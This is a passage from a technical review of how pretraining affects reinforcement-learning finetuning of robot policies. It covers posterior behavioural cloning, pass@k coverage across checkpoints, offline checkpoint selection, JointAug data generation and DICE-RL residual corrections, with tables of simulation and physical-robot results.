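The practical algorithm can miss actions that the theoretical version covers. The counting formula gives some probability to every action the demonstrator might have taken, but the ensemble adds noise only around the recorded action, and only as much as its networks' predictions differ. If every demonstration approaches a cup from the left, all the networks will probably predict a movement from the left, so the trained policy will hardly ever approach from the right.

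### Results in simulation

Wagenmaker and colleagues compared PostBC with ordinary cloning and with a version that adds the same amount of noise in every state. They tuned that version's noise level separately. On Libero they trained one policy on 16 kitchen tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. On Robomimic they trained a separate policy for each of three tasks: lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg.

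For Best-of-N, a critic learned from 1,000 or 2,000 rollouts (attempts) by each policy, then chose among the actions that policy proposed. Each cell below gives the success rates in percent for cloning, fixed noise and PostBC, in that order.

| Tasks | Before finetuning | Best-of-N, 1,000 rollouts | Best-of-N, 2,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 / 20.9 / 23.5 | 33.1 / 43.1 / 55.1 | 36.3 / 47.6 / 63.4 |
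| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 / 68.0 / 69.7 | 59.4 / 61.5 / 74.2 | 68.1 / 76.1 / 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 / 42.3 / 44.7 | 70.3 / 77.9 / 75.0 | 76.9 / 82.4 / 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 / 17.8 / 18.1 | 44.8 / 48.1 / 52.4 | 54.4 / 54.2 / 56.8 |

On Libero, the three policies started within three points of each other, but after 2,000 rollouts PostBC was 27 points ahead of cloning. Doubling the number of rollouts added eight points for PostBC and only three for cloning, as one would expect if the clone's range of actions was limiting its improvement.

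Fixed noise achieved about two fifths of PostBC's improvement on Libero, raising the final score from 36.3% to 47.6%, although it slightly lowered the score before finetuning. On Can, it scored higher than PostBC with 1,000 rollouts and about two points lower with 2,000. On Square, all three methods were within the margin of error after 2,000 rollouts. Almost any kind of variety in the actions seems to help, and matching it to the uncertainty helps more on some tasks than on others.

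The amount of data probably explains some of these differences. The Best-of-N policies for Can and Square learned from 300 demonstrations each, and with that much data the clone should already cover most of what the demonstrators do. Another experiment on Square varied the number of demonstrations and finetuned with DSRL, an RL method that chooses a diffusion policy's starting noise. PostBC's results hardly depended on the number of demonstrations, while cloning and fixed noise did much worse with few. With 50 demonstrations, all three did equally well.

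In the main DSRL experiments, the policies learned from only 5 demonstrations for Lift, 10 for Can and 30 for Square. On Lift and Can, PostBC reached a 75% success rate with about half as many samples as cloning, and on Square it clearly beat both alternatives. On seven Libero tasks, DSRL improved the PostBC policies efficiently but failed with the other two kinds. DPPO, which changes the diffusion policy's weights, needed about half as many samples to reach 75% on Square when it started from PostBC. So PostBC also helps methods that do more than select among the initial policy's actions.

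Recordings of the robot arm's movements in a task that involved putting a bowl into a drawer show that PostBC explored the widest range of positions around the bowl, where the task is hardest to get right. The fixed-noise policy varied less there and also interacted with a plate unrelated to the task.

### Results on a physical robot

Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested the method on a WidowX robot arm, using ten human demonstrations of putting a toy ear of corn into a pot. They finetuned on the same task and on a new one, picking up a banana instead of the corn. A person reset the scene for each of the 100 attempts per task, and the researchers tested each version 20 times.

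| Task | Cloning, before → after Best-of-N | PostBC, before → after Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3 → 5 of 20 | 7 → 13 of 20 |
| Pick up banana | 2 → 10 of 20 | 4 → 16 of 20 |

PostBC did better in both tasks, but 20 trials are not many. If the two methods were equally good, a final gap as large as the one for corn would occur by chance about one time in 40, and one as large as the banana gap about one time in ten. The researchers also reported each method's best results across several values of N and several lengths of critic training, so all the final counts are probably somewhat too high. PostBC also did better in the simulations, which have much smaller errors.

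### Is the benefit in exploration or in the choice of actions?

A wider range of actions could help by giving the critic more varied attempts to learn from, or by giving it better options to choose from when the robot acts. Best-of-N can use a different policy for each role, so Wagenmaker and colleagues tried all four combinations on Robomimic Lift with 2,000 rollouts.

| Policy that collects the critic's training data | Policy that proposes actions in the test | Success rate |
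|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Cloning | 68.1% |
| Cloning | PostBC | 82.7% |
| PostBC | Cloning | 29.4% |
| PostBC | PostBC | 81.3% |

When PostBC proposed the actions, the choice of policy used to collect the data made no real difference, but when the clone proposed them, data from PostBC made the result much worse. The researchers conclude that PostBC helps mainly by providing a wider choice of actions at test time.

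The 29.4% result is strange because the clone succeeded about 70% of the time without any critic, so this critic must have favored bad actions. The clone's proposals may be so similar that the critic's errors determine which one is selected. But that would also apply to a critic trained on the clone's own data, which lowered success far less. This critic may also have been trained on few examples close to the clone's actions.

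Lift is also a poor test of exploration, because the clone already succeeds in most of its attempts and the critic gets plenty of successes to learn from. In the three-action example, the clone never succeeds, and a wider choice at test time would be useless without data showing which action is good. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion only for tasks where the initial policy is already fairly good. For DSRL and DPPO, the same policy both explores and acts, so the two effects cannot be separated.

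### Tests by other researchers

In 2026, two other groups compared PostBC with their own methods and found much smaller benefits. One of those methods is TMRL, which Sun and colleagues list with PostBC as work that changes pretraining to improve later RL.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, tested policies on tasks outside their training data, including finding the way through a maze larger than any in the data and moving a cube from new starting positions. For the cube, pass@K before finetuning was zero at every K for both cloning and PostBC. After finetuning with DSRL, the cloned policy reached about 90% in the maze and almost zero on the cube, and PostBC performed about as well on both tasks.

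Hong and colleagues blame the noise that PostBC adds, which is independent from one step to the next, so the robot arm jitters around its usual path instead of taking a different one. Their alternative adds noise to the policy's inputs during pretraining. With noisy inputs, the policy produces actions that suit a range of similar situations, including coherent movements from elsewhere in the data. During finetuning, RL also learns how much noise to add to the inputs at each moment. In one robot task, it added a lot while the arm reached for the object and less once the arm had hold of it. The method came close to 100% on both the maze and the cube.

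These tasks are harder than the ones PostBC was designed for. Its theory concerns tasks the demonstrator has shown, and the banana on the physical robot was only a mild change from the corn. PostBC's actions should in principle still vary most in states it has never seen, but networks trained on similar data may agree even when they are all wrong, which would make the added noise too small.

Chew Chia and colleagues used a task that the demonstrations did cover, in which a simulated robot with a suction gripper unloads four boxes from a truck. All policies learned from demonstrations of 2,000 versions of the task. PostBC widened the range of actions only slightly compared with cloning, and before any search its policy succeeded far less often, contrary to the finding that PostBC preserves the initial success rate. They explain that random noise around a recorded action widens the distribution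 but does not add the other actions the demonstrator could have chosen, such as grasping a different box.

Their solution, vine sampling, records those other actions directly. At a random tenth of the steps, the demonstrator supplies ten different plans from the same state. The resulting policy was closer to the demonstrator than one trained by ordinary cloning on the same number of examples. It also did best in Best-of-N, and repeated training on its own best results improved it further. In one situation, ten samples from this policy covered three of the four possible grasps, while ten from the clone all chose the same one. Drawing 100 actions from the clone instead of 10 helped, but it still did much worse than the vine-sampled policy.

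Vine sampling needs a demonstrator that can act repeatedly from the same state, such as a planning program or a person working in a simulator that can be reset. For the truck task, collecting the data this way took about 30 times as much computation. PostBC works with existing recordings, which may be all a developer has.

Both groups were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune PostBC carefully. But their explanations are compatible. PostBC adds small variations around what the demonstrator did, which help most when the robot needs a slightly different version of a recorded movement, as in grasping a bowl, and much less when it needs a completely different movement. *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to policies that learn from recorded data with rewards, injecting noise throughout pretraining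 and later using the resulting variety for exploration.

### Language models

Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that PostBC could help in pretraining or SFT for language models, but leave this to future work. The counting formula would not transfer directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 1/(A + H) is less than one in 100,000, so the guarantee would hold even if a token the demonstrator sometimes uses became almost impossible. Nearly every text a model sees is also unique after the first few words, so almost every state would count as unfamiliar. A useful version would need a better estimate of where the model is uncertain, and training an ensemble of large models to get one would be expensive.

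The closest existing work changes SFT to keep the model's choices varied. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports, in one comparison, 58.7% after GRPO when the model first had this kind of SFT, against 53.7% when it had ordinary SFT. In Aphale and Liu's programming experiment, longer SFT made the answers less varied, and GRPO stopped producing gains sooner. The checkpoint with the least SFT reached its best score at step 250, and the one with the most SFT reached its best at step 50. Language-model developers can also do something like vine sampling by training on several answers to the same prompt, and Chew Chia and colleagues cite evidence that the gains grow with the number of answers.

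### Necessary in some cases, but not shown to be sufficient

High action coverage doesn't by itself make a policy easy to finetune. A policy that chooses at random among four actions has a γ of at least 1/4, higher than the 1/14 that PostBC guarantees in the earlier example. But if a task takes ten steps and only one action is right at each, the random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts. PostBC therefore also has to preserve the clone's performance, because a policy can cover every individual action well and still rarely complete a whole sequence.

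Wagenmaker and colleagues use a three-action example to prove that action coverage is necessary in some cases for finetuning to match the demonstrator, but they acknowledge that coverage gives no guarantee about how many attempts finetuning will need. They leave open which property of a pretrained policy would be enough for efficient finetuning without special exploration methods, which developers rarely use.

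## Coverage, reliability and the variety of failures in robot pretraining

Posterior behavioural cloning changes pretraining so that a robot policy keeps more of the demonstrator's actions. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun and colleagues instead study how coverage changes during ordinary behavioural cloning and which checkpoint is best to finetune. They find that long pretraining can produce a policy that succeeds more often on average but from fewer starting arrangements. An earlier study by two of the same researchers reports that the variety of a policy's failures affects how easily RL can correct them.

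### Success concentrates on the easy starting positions

Sun and colleagues trained diffusion policies from camera images on five simulated tasks from MimicGen, a benchmark in which a program generates demonstrations from a few human ones. They trained each policy on 200 demonstrations for 800 epochs. They also trained π0.5, a large general-purpose robot model that takes camera images and written instructions, on 65 kitchen tasks from the simulator RoboCasa, with 100 demonstrations per task. They measured pass@k over 500 starting arrangements on the MimicGen tasks and 50 on each RoboCasa task they tested.

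In both settings, pass@k peaked earlier in pretraining for larger k. Pass@1 kept rising or levelled off after pass@k at large k had started to fall.

This can happen because 1 − (1 − q)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is concave in the success rate q, rising steeply when q is small and flattening as q grows. With k = 10, raising q from 10% to 11% adds nearly four points to pass@10, while raising it from 60% to 61% adds about 0.002 points. If training lowers q on a hard arrangement and raises it by the same amount on an easy one, average pass@1 stays the same and average pass@10 falls.

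Suppose half of the arrangements are easy and half are hard, and that training between two checkpoints changes their success rates as follows.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on easy arrangements | 60% | 80% |
| Success rate on hard arrangements | 10% | 2% |
| Pass@1 | 35% | 41% |
| Pass@10 | 82.6% | 59.1% |

The later checkpoint is better for a robot that gets one attempt, but it produces far fewer successes on hard arrangements. Between the two checkpoints, the policy moves from something like policy A in the first section, which fails by chance, towards policy B, which always fails on the same problems.

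Sun and colleagues checked for this directly on the MimicGen task Threading by running each checkpoint 32 times from each of the 500 arrangements. Early in training, the share of arrangements with no successes fell and the whole distribution improved. Later, that share rose again, and the share with many successes also rose.

Results on a physical arm also suggest that success varies by situation. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports that taking the best of a handful of runs raised a diffusion policy's success rate from 31% to 48%, and concludes that the policy can often produce successful movements but doesn't do so reliably. But if the policy had a 31% chance of success in every situation, the best of just two runs would have succeeded 52% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that in some situations the policy almost never succeeded.

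### Finetuning from an earlier checkpoint and from the final one

To find out whether the lost coverage matters, Sun and colleagues finetuned the final checkpoint from each pretraining run and an earlier one with a similar pass@1 but a higher pass@k at large k. They used four kinds of finetuning.

**Retraining on successful runs.** They ran both checkpoints the same number of times, kept the successful runs, and trained a new policy on these and the original demonstrations. This is often called filtered behavioural cloning.

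The researchers trained a separate critic on runs from each checkpoint, including failures. Both critics then scored the same eight possible movements in states neither had seen. To estimate each movement's true value, the researchers continued from it 16 times in the simulator and counted the successes. A critic's accuracy is the share of movement pairs it ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

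**Residual RL.** A small second network learned corrections to the pretrained policy's movements, while the pretrained policy itself stayed fixed.

**SFT.** On RoboCasa only, they continued imitation training from both checkpoints on the same demonstrations of the target tasks.

The table gives the results of the first two tests on the two tasks that Sun and colleagues used for them.

| Task | Measure | From the earlier checkpoint | From the final checkpoint |
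|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | Pass@1 after retraining | 37.1% | 32.1% |
| Threading | Pass@32 after retraining | 88.6% | 81.2% |
| Threading | Critic's ranking accuracy | 53.4% | 52.1% |
| Mug Cleanup | Pass@1 after retraining | 55.8% | 50.2% |
| Mug Cleanup | Pass@32 after retraining | 91.4% | 86.6% |
| Mug Cleanup | Critic's ranking accuracy | 58.9% | 54.7% |

The earlier checkpoint led to a policy that scored about five points higher on pass@1 in both tasks. Sun and colleagues explain that, for the same number of runs, a policy with lower coverage succeeds on fewer arrangements, so the new training data are less varied.

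The critic results are much weaker evidence. On Threading, both critics barely beat guessing, and the gap between them is 1.3 points. The test itself is probably part of the problem, because 16 simulator runs give only a rough estimate of a movement's value. If one movement truly succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, the estimates put them in the wrong order more than one time in five. Such errors pull both accuracies towards 50% and could hide a larger difference. The table also doesn't show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

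Residual RL, which adds corrections to the pretrained policy, did better from the earlier checkpoint than from the final one on all five MimicGen tasks, with both 200 and 500 pretraining demonstrations and three random seeds per run. OGPO, which updates the whole pretrained policy, did better from the earlier checkpoint on four of five tasks. The OGPO runs used the simulator's exact state instead of camera images. They also needed a million steps of critic training before policy updates began, because learning was much slower or stalled with fewer.

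Chew Chia and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated truck-unloading task. A checkpoint saved after 20,000 training steps succeeded about as often as one saved after 100,000, but its movements were more varied and it improved more under Best-of-N. The earlier checkpoint still did worse in the search than the policy trained on several recorded plans per state.

On RoboCasa, SFT from the earlier checkpoint gave higher pass@1 and pass@32 throughout finetuning than SFT from the final checkpoint. This is harder to explain by coverage, because SFT uses fixed demonstrations, so a wider range of movements shouldn't help the policy collect better data. The final checkpoint may have fitted its pretraining data too closely and become harder to change, as Springer and colleagues found for language models. If so, overfitting may partly explain both its lower pass@k and its poorer finetuning.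 Comparing checkpoints from one run cannot separate the effects of coverage and overfitting, because coverage falls as overfitting grows.

Higher coverage does not always make a checkpoint a better starting point. Sun and colleagues tried residual RL from checkpoints saved much earlier, at epoch 100 or 200, which had even higher coverage but a lower pass@1. These policies could do worse at first but, on some tasks, overtook the others after enough online practice. The best starting point therefore depended on the task and on how many online attempts were available. Sun and colleagues say that pass@k at large k does not rank all checkpoints for finetuning, and recommend it for comparing checkpoints with a similar pass@1. Kang and colleagues make a broader claim for language models, where pass@64 ranked SFT checkpoints well even when their pass@1 differed.

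In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), retraining a robot policy on its own successful runs helped only slightly and inconsistently. Kripner and Straka finetuned π0.5 to move a chess king between named squares, then added the policy's successful runs to its training data. The new policy was about three points better than plain cloning at two intermediate lengths of training, but no better at the longest. Residual RL did not raise success in any of four runs. Kripner and Straka collected the runs with policies that had already trained for 165,000 updates, and they did not measure pass@k, so they can't show whether a policy with more coverage would have produced more useful data. Their result shows that the choice of checkpoint matters only if the finetuning method works.

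### Why coverage falls late in training

Sun and colleagues trace the loss of coverage to overfitting. They divided 1,000 Threading demonstrations into two training sets of 200 and a test set of 600, and trained one policy on each training set. Given the same test observations and starting noise, the two policies' movements first became more alike during training, then grew apart. If both policies were still learning the general task, they should have kept converging. Each policy's movements also became closer to its own training set, relative to the distance between that set and the demonstrator's movements in the test set.

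Splitting a diffusion policy's training loss by the amount of noise in the action shows where the overfitting occurs. Later checkpoints had a lower loss than earlier ones at every noise level on the training demonstrations. On new demonstrations, they had a higher loss when there was little noise left to remove, which is when the policy settles the fine details of a movement.

To test whether these last steps affect success, Sun and colleagues mixed two Threading checkpoints. They used the network from epoch 800 for eight of the policy's ten denoising steps and the network from epoch 200 for two consecutive steps. Using the earlier network for any of the first four pairs of steps made little difference. Using it for the last pair restored most of its advantage in pass@10 and lowered pass@1, so for these checkpoints most of the trade-off comes from the last two steps.

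A simple count suggests why these steps are vulnerable. To remove noise from an action, the network can learn from training examples whose observation is similar to the current one and whose action is close enough to have produced the noisy action. The expected number of such examples is roughly proportional to

n × (density of similar observations) × (density of similar actions) × r^d,

where n is the number of training examples, r is the noise level relative to the action, and d is the number of dimensions in which actions vary. With d = 10, halving the noise leaves about a thousandth as many examples. The network then has little to generalise from and can lower its training loss by memorising. In line with this, the loss on new demonstrations rose more for observations with few similar training examples. The calculation doesn't predict when a real network will start to overfit, however,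 and Sun and colleagues don't use it for that.

The decline in pass@10 on Threading persisted when the learning-rate schedule, the procedure for generating actions or the size of the denoising network changed, with sizes ranging from 24 million to a billion parameters. Freezing the part of the network that processes images didn't prevent it either. Coverage also fell in all five tasks when policies received the simulator's exact state instead of images. A lower learning rate delayed the fall in pass@10 but also the rise in pass@1. Training on 500 demonstrations instead of 200 generally reduced the loss of coverage and sometimes delayed it.

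In Chen and colleagues' path-finding experiment, by contrast, a language-style model lost coverage even though every batch contained new examples. Falling pass@k can therefore have more than one cause, and more data may not fix all of them.

The learning rate also complicates comparisons between checkpoints. In the chess task, Kripner and Straka saved checkpoints while training at a constant learning rate, then continued training from each with a learning rate that fell to zero. One checkpoint succeeded in 29% of trials before this short cool-down and 60% after it. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may therefore look less reliable than it would be after a cool-down. Sun and colleagues tested network weights averaged over many updates. This probably removes some of the problem, since averaging worked nearly as well as a cool-down in the chess task. Neither group tested whether a cool-down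 preserves an early checkpoint's coverage. If it does, a developer might gain reliability without giving up as much coverage.

### Choosing a checkpoint without running the robot

Estimating pass@k on a real robot is impractical, so Sun and colleagues propose a rule that uses only demonstrations held out of training. The rule starts from action error, the squared difference between a movement the policy generates and the one the demonstrator made from the same observation.

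An obvious substitute for pass@k would be to draw k movements for each observation and keep only the smallest error. This picks checkpoints that are too early. An undertrained policy may produce one excellent movement among 64 and many bad ones, and a robot that needs dozens of good movements in a row will soon meet a bad one. The rule therefore looks at the whole range of errors:

1. For each test observation, the policy generates many movements. The researchers sort their errors and record the error at each percentile.
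2. They average each percentile's error over all the observations, and repeat this for every checkpoint.
3. For each percentile, they convert the logarithm of the error to a scale from 0 for the best checkpoint to 1 for the worst.
4. The average over percentiles below 50 is the coverage score, which shows whether the policy can still produce movements close to the demonstrator's. The average over percentiles above 50 is the reliability score, which shows how bad its poorer movements are. Low is good for both.
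5. The rule picks the checkpoint for which the worse of the two scores is lowest.

For example, suppose an early checkpoint scores 0.1 on coverage and 0.9 on reliability, a middle one scores 0.3 and 0.25, and a late one scores 0.8 and 0.05. Lower scores are better, so the worse scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and the rule picks the middle checkpoint because its worse score is the lowest.

On Threading with 200 demonstrations, the rule selected epoch 350, the same checkpoint that Sun and colleagues chose by applying a similar principle to the measured pass@k. In the other settings, the two choices were close. When they extended the Threading run from 800 to 1,600 epochs, the rule still selected an intermediate checkpoint. With this rule, the developer doesn't have to choose a value of k or decide how to weigh coverage against reliability.

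They also tried the rule on a physical robot that pushes a T-shaped block into position, training on 680 human demonstrations and keeping 60 for the rule. The rule selected the checkpoint from epoch 46 of 200. Over five runs from each of 20 starting positions, this checkpoint had a 10% higher pass@1 and a 20% higher pass@5 than the final one. That amounts to at most ten more successes in 100 runs and four more starting positions solved, which could be luck. They did not finetune either policy with RL on the robot. They trained one model on each policy's runs to predict future camera images, and the model trained on the earlier checkpoint's runs made somewhat better predictions.

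Action error is an imperfect predictor of success on a robot. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task and compared their errors with their success in 930 runs on a physical arm. For the diffusion policy and a similar model, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training, while action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. This supports Sun and colleagues' use of action error instead of the loss. But Cowling found that action error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and that it did not predict which of several policies trained on the same data would do best.

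One of Cowling's diffusion policies had the lowest action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this problem, because the demonstrator always starts moving. These results suggest that a developer should run the chosen checkpoint on the robot a few times before starting RL. They don't refute the rule, because Cowling tested finished policies rather than successive checkpoints from one training run.

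The coverage score also measures how well the policy can reproduce a single recorded movement, so it may miss alternatives that RL could use. If the demonstrator grasped a cup by the rim, a policy that grasps it by the handle has a large error even if its grasp would work.

### Generating extra training data

Selecting a checkpoint can only find the best compromise within a completed training run. If coverage falls because the policy memorises a small dataset, more data should prevent the fall. Sun and colleagues therefore propose JointAug, in which they train a second diffusion model to generate matching pairs of observations (including camera images) and actions, then train the policy on equal amounts of real and generated data.

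The generator can memorise the demonstrations too, so they use only checkpoints from the period when its actions start to be closer to its training data than to other demonstrations of the task. Using any one of these checkpoints instead of a mixture of five gave similar results.

With JointAug, pass@10 no longer fell late in training on the MimicGen tasks, and pass@1 matched or exceeded that of ordinary cloning. Residual RL did much better when it started from the final JointAug policy than from the final cloned policy, and often at least as well as when it started from the checkpoint that the offline rule selected. The largest difference came on a harder version of an assembly task with 500 demonstrations, where JointAug raised pass@10 before RL from below 10% to about 80%. After RL, the JointAug policy succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the cloned policy stayed near zero. This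 result shows how much pretraining can matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because JointAug also raised pass@1 on this task.

Sun and colleagues also compared JointAug with PostBC, which raised pass@10 too, but lowered pass@1 on some tasks. They suggest that PostBC's random changes to an action can make it unsuitable for the recorded observation, whereas JointAug generates the action and observation together. The amount of noise may also have contributed, since Sun and colleagues used a noise weight of 2 on the MimicGen tasks, twice the weight that typically worked well for Wagenmaker and colleagues.

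Training with noisy inputs, the pretraining part of Hong and colleagues' method, did not preserve coverage in these tests either. But Hong and colleagues added the noise to the output of a large pretrained vision-language model, which may represent similar situations more closely together than the small image network Sun and colleagues used. Sun and colleagues also left out the part of the method in which RL adjusts the noise.

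Sun and colleagues used a simpler version on RoboCasa because generating images for a large robot model takes a lot of compute. They took the checkpoint selected by the offline rule, measured how much its actions varied for each training observation, and continued training with random noise of the same spread added to the recorded actions. This improved pass@1 and preserved pass@k at large k. After SFT, the resulting policy performed about as well as the selected checkpoint, so on RoboCasa adding noise avoided the harm of longer training but brought no further gain.

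### DICE-RL and the variety of failures

The residual RL method in these experiments is DICE-RL, which Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, introduced. For a given observation s and starting noise z, a pretrained diffusion or flow policy produces one definite movement. (Flow policies are close relatives of diffusion policies that also turn noise into actions.) DICE-RL keeps this policy fixed and trains a small network to add a correction:

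action = pretrained movement(s, z) + correction(s, z).

The correction depends on z, so the network can adjust each of the policy's possible movements differently. Training works as follows:

1. The robot considers 16 corrected movements at each decision and carries out the one that the critic rates highest.
2. The critic learns from these runs, which earn a reward only for success, and from the original demonstrations.
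3. The correction network learns to increase the critic's rating, minus a penalty on the size of the correction. The penalty keeps the robot close to movements that the pretrained policy could have produced.
4. The method drops the penalty when the critic rates the corrected movement at least as high as the original and its estimate stays a set margin below the return recorded for that state. This lets the network keep useful large corrections without chasing the critic's overestimates.

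DICE-RL depends heavily on the pretrained policy, since it searches only near the movements that policy proposes. Sun and Song therefore asked what makes a policy easy to improve, and defined three measures. They start from states in the demonstrations, draw several movements from the pretrained policy in each, and call a movement a in state s good if

Q(s, a) ≥ α × G(s),

where Q is the critic's estimate, G(s) is the discounted return that followed in the demonstration, and α is a fixed threshold.

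- **Good-mode coverage** is the share of movements that are good, averaged over states.
- **Bad-mode coverage** is the remaining share, or 1 minus good-mode coverage.
- **Bad-mode entropy** measures how spread out the bad movements are. For each number in the movement, such as one joint's position at one moment, the researchers divide the range from −1 to 1 into 50 bins and compute the entropy of the bad movements across the bins. They then average over all the numbers and states.

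If all the bad movements fall into one bin, the entropy is 0. If they spread evenly over ten bins, it is ln 10, or about 2.3.

The idea behind bad-mode entropy is that RL can correct a consistent mistake with little practice. If a robot always lowers a peg 5 mm to the left of its hole, RL can learn the same correction, moving right, from every failed run. If the robot misses by different amounts in every direction, the correction network has to learn a different adjustment for each case, and each failed run helps it learn only some of them.

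Good-mode coverage is how often a policy draws a good movement, averaged over states. It is like pass@1 for single movements, and it differs from the coverage that pass@k measures at large k. A policy that draws a good movement half the time in every state has the same good-mode coverage as one that always draws one in half of the states and never in the rest.

### Demonstrations from many people

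Sun and Song compared policies trained on two sets of demonstrations from Robomimic, one by proficient operators and one by a mixed group. *DIA* (2026) describes the mixed set as 300 demonstrations per task by six operators of differing skill, including hesitations, retries and poor grasps. The proficient set is cleaner but much less diverse.

On Transport, a long task with two robot arms, the policy trained on the mixed set had higher good-mode coverage and did better before RL than the policy trained on the proficient set, but it did worse after RL. Its bad-mode entropy was substantially higher, and Sun and Song conclude that its more varied failures made RL less consistent and less efficient.

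Here the better initial policy gave the worse final one, but this is a single comparison on a single task. The two datasets differ in skill, speed and strategy as well as in the failures they lead to. To show that the variety of failures caused the difference, an experiment would have to change that variety while keeping good-mode coverage the same.

The labels also depend on a learned critic, so if it overrates some movements, the measures count them as good. DICE-RL trains its critic during finetuning, so a developer who wanted these labels before RL would need to train a critic first. That takes robot runs, which makes the measures less useful for choosing a checkpoint. The critic may also be less accurate for the policy trained on mixed data, whose movements are more varied.

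The threshold could also favour the mixed set. The return G(s) is discounted, so it is lower when a demonstrator takes longer to finish. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, a demonstration with 60 decisions left has a return of 0.55, and one with 100 decisions left has a return of 0.37. If each policy is judged at states from its own dataset, slow demonstrations lower the threshold, and more of the policy's movements count as good. The mixed set contains hesitations and retries, so part of its higher good-mode coverage might come from a lower threshold. This bias can't explain the whole pattern, because the policy trained on the mixed set performed better before RL.

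Bad-mode entropy tends to be lower for a policy with more good movements, because fewer bad ones remain to measure. If a state has only four bad movements, the entropy can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39, however varied the policy is. This bias makes the finding more credible, because on Transport the policy trained on mixed data had more good movements and still had the higher bad-mode entropy.

### The checkpoint sweep

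Sun and Song also finetuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. As cloning continued, good-mode coverage fell and the movements, including the bad ones, became less varied. Intermediate checkpoints gave the best results after RL. They still produced a fair number of good movements, and their bad movements were already less varied than at earlier checkpoints.

This agrees with the later finding that intermediate checkpoints are good starting points, but the explanations differ slightly. In the later study, the typical movement kept getting closer to the demonstrator's, and pass@1 kept rising or levelled off, while rare successes disappeared. In the earlier study, even the average share of good movements fell. The studies used different tasks and measures, and a critic's rating need not change in the same direction as a policy's success rate.

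The sweep is also weak evidence that varied failures matter. Good-mode coverage and bad-mode entropy both fell during training, so if one mattered early and the other late, RL should work best from an intermediate checkpoint. But the same would happen if undertraining hurt RL in any other way, such as by leaving the policy with a low chance of completing the task. Transport remains the main evidence for failure variety as a separate property.

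When Sun and Song increased the number of proficient demonstrations on Transport from 50 to 150, RL needed less practice and reached higher peak performance.

### How RL sharpens a robot policy

DICE-RL's best-known result is on Tool Hang, where a robot must assemble a small stand and hang a tool on it. The policy pretrained on 50 demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time, which rose to more than 90% after about 2,000 episodes of practice. Sun and Song tested on 300 new starting arrangements and averaged over five random seeds, so this result is more solid than most in the area. They also report reliable performance after RL on three physical assembly tasks, including inserting a gear with about 1 mm of tolerance, based on 30 trials per tested checkpoint.

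To see how the policy had changed, they sampled movements from it before and after RL, in states from the demonstrations. The variety of the movements fell most in the states where their estimated value rose most. In one run of Tool Hang, the variety fell sharply just before and during insertion, when precision matters, and much less while the arm moved through open space. In the physical task of fitting a belt around two pulleys, the largest changes came at the points where the pretrained policy usually failed.

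This is sharpening in the sense used for language models, since RL moves probability towards good movements that the initial policy could already produce or nearly produce. DICE-RL's corrections can also take the robot somewhat beyond those movements. However, the link between value and variety is partly built into the method, because the network learns to raise the critic's rating and the same critic supplies the value estimates. The higher success rate on Tool Hang is independent evidence that the policy improved, but not that narrowing caused the improvement.

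Sun and Song also found that the finetuned policy was more stable. When they started it from pairs of nearby states, the distance between the two runs changed less than it did for the pretrained policy or the demonstrations. Its success rate also fell more slowly when they randomly disturbed the robot's actions. They do not claim that RL made the policy better in unfamiliar situations.

*RoboFFT* (2026) reports a similar narrowing with a different finetuning method. At decisive moments, such as grasping and aligning an object, the average movement improved and the movements became less varied. The paper warns that its plots can't show whether the policy lost any useful alternatives. Losing them could be a problem if the policy needs one later, and *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) proposes a finetuning method designed to prevent this loss.

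RL can improve a policy without making its actions less varied. *FLAG* (2026) trained a policy for a simulated dog to trot, using a form of RL that rewards varied actions. The actions stayed about as spread out throughout training but moved to a different region of the action space. To test whether narrowing alone would have been enough, the researchers concentrated the policy's actions at test time by shrinking its starting noise. This recovered at most about 8% of the return at any checkpoint. How much RL narrows a policy probably depends on the precision of the task as well as on the training method, since a dog can improve its trot with many slightly different movements, while a gear fits onto its rod in only a few ways.

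## How the finetuning method and the value function change what the initial policy must supply

An initial policy can be a good starting point for one RL method and a poor one for another. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) finetuned the same cloned policy with several methods on the simulated Can task. Their own method, FPO++, reached a high success rate, while two versions of DPPO failed. The DPPO versions also succeeded when they started from a better clone.

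Finetuning methods differ in how far they can move a policy from its initial behaviour. The less a method can change the policy, the more the initial policy must already be able to do.

| Method | What RL learns | What the initial policy must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | A critic that picks among the policy's movements | A good movement among N draws |
| Steering the noise (DSRL) | Which starting noise to use | Some starting noise that leads to a good movement |
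| Small corrections (DICE-RL and other residual methods) | A limited change to each movement | A movement close to a good one |
| Updating the weights (DPPO, FPO++) | The policy itself | Occasional success during exploration |

In principle, only the methods in the last row can reach any behaviour the network can represent. But they search by running the current policy, so they can fail for lack of successes, as DPPO did on Can. The other methods can also fail because they cannot produce the right movement.

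Some methods combine several of these approaches. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* uses EXPO, which draws eight movements from the policy, proposes a limited correction to each, and executes whichever of the sixteen original and corrected movements the critic scores highest. *OGPO* (2026) describes a stronger version of DSRL that adds Best-of-N and imitation of past successes.

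### Steering the starting noise

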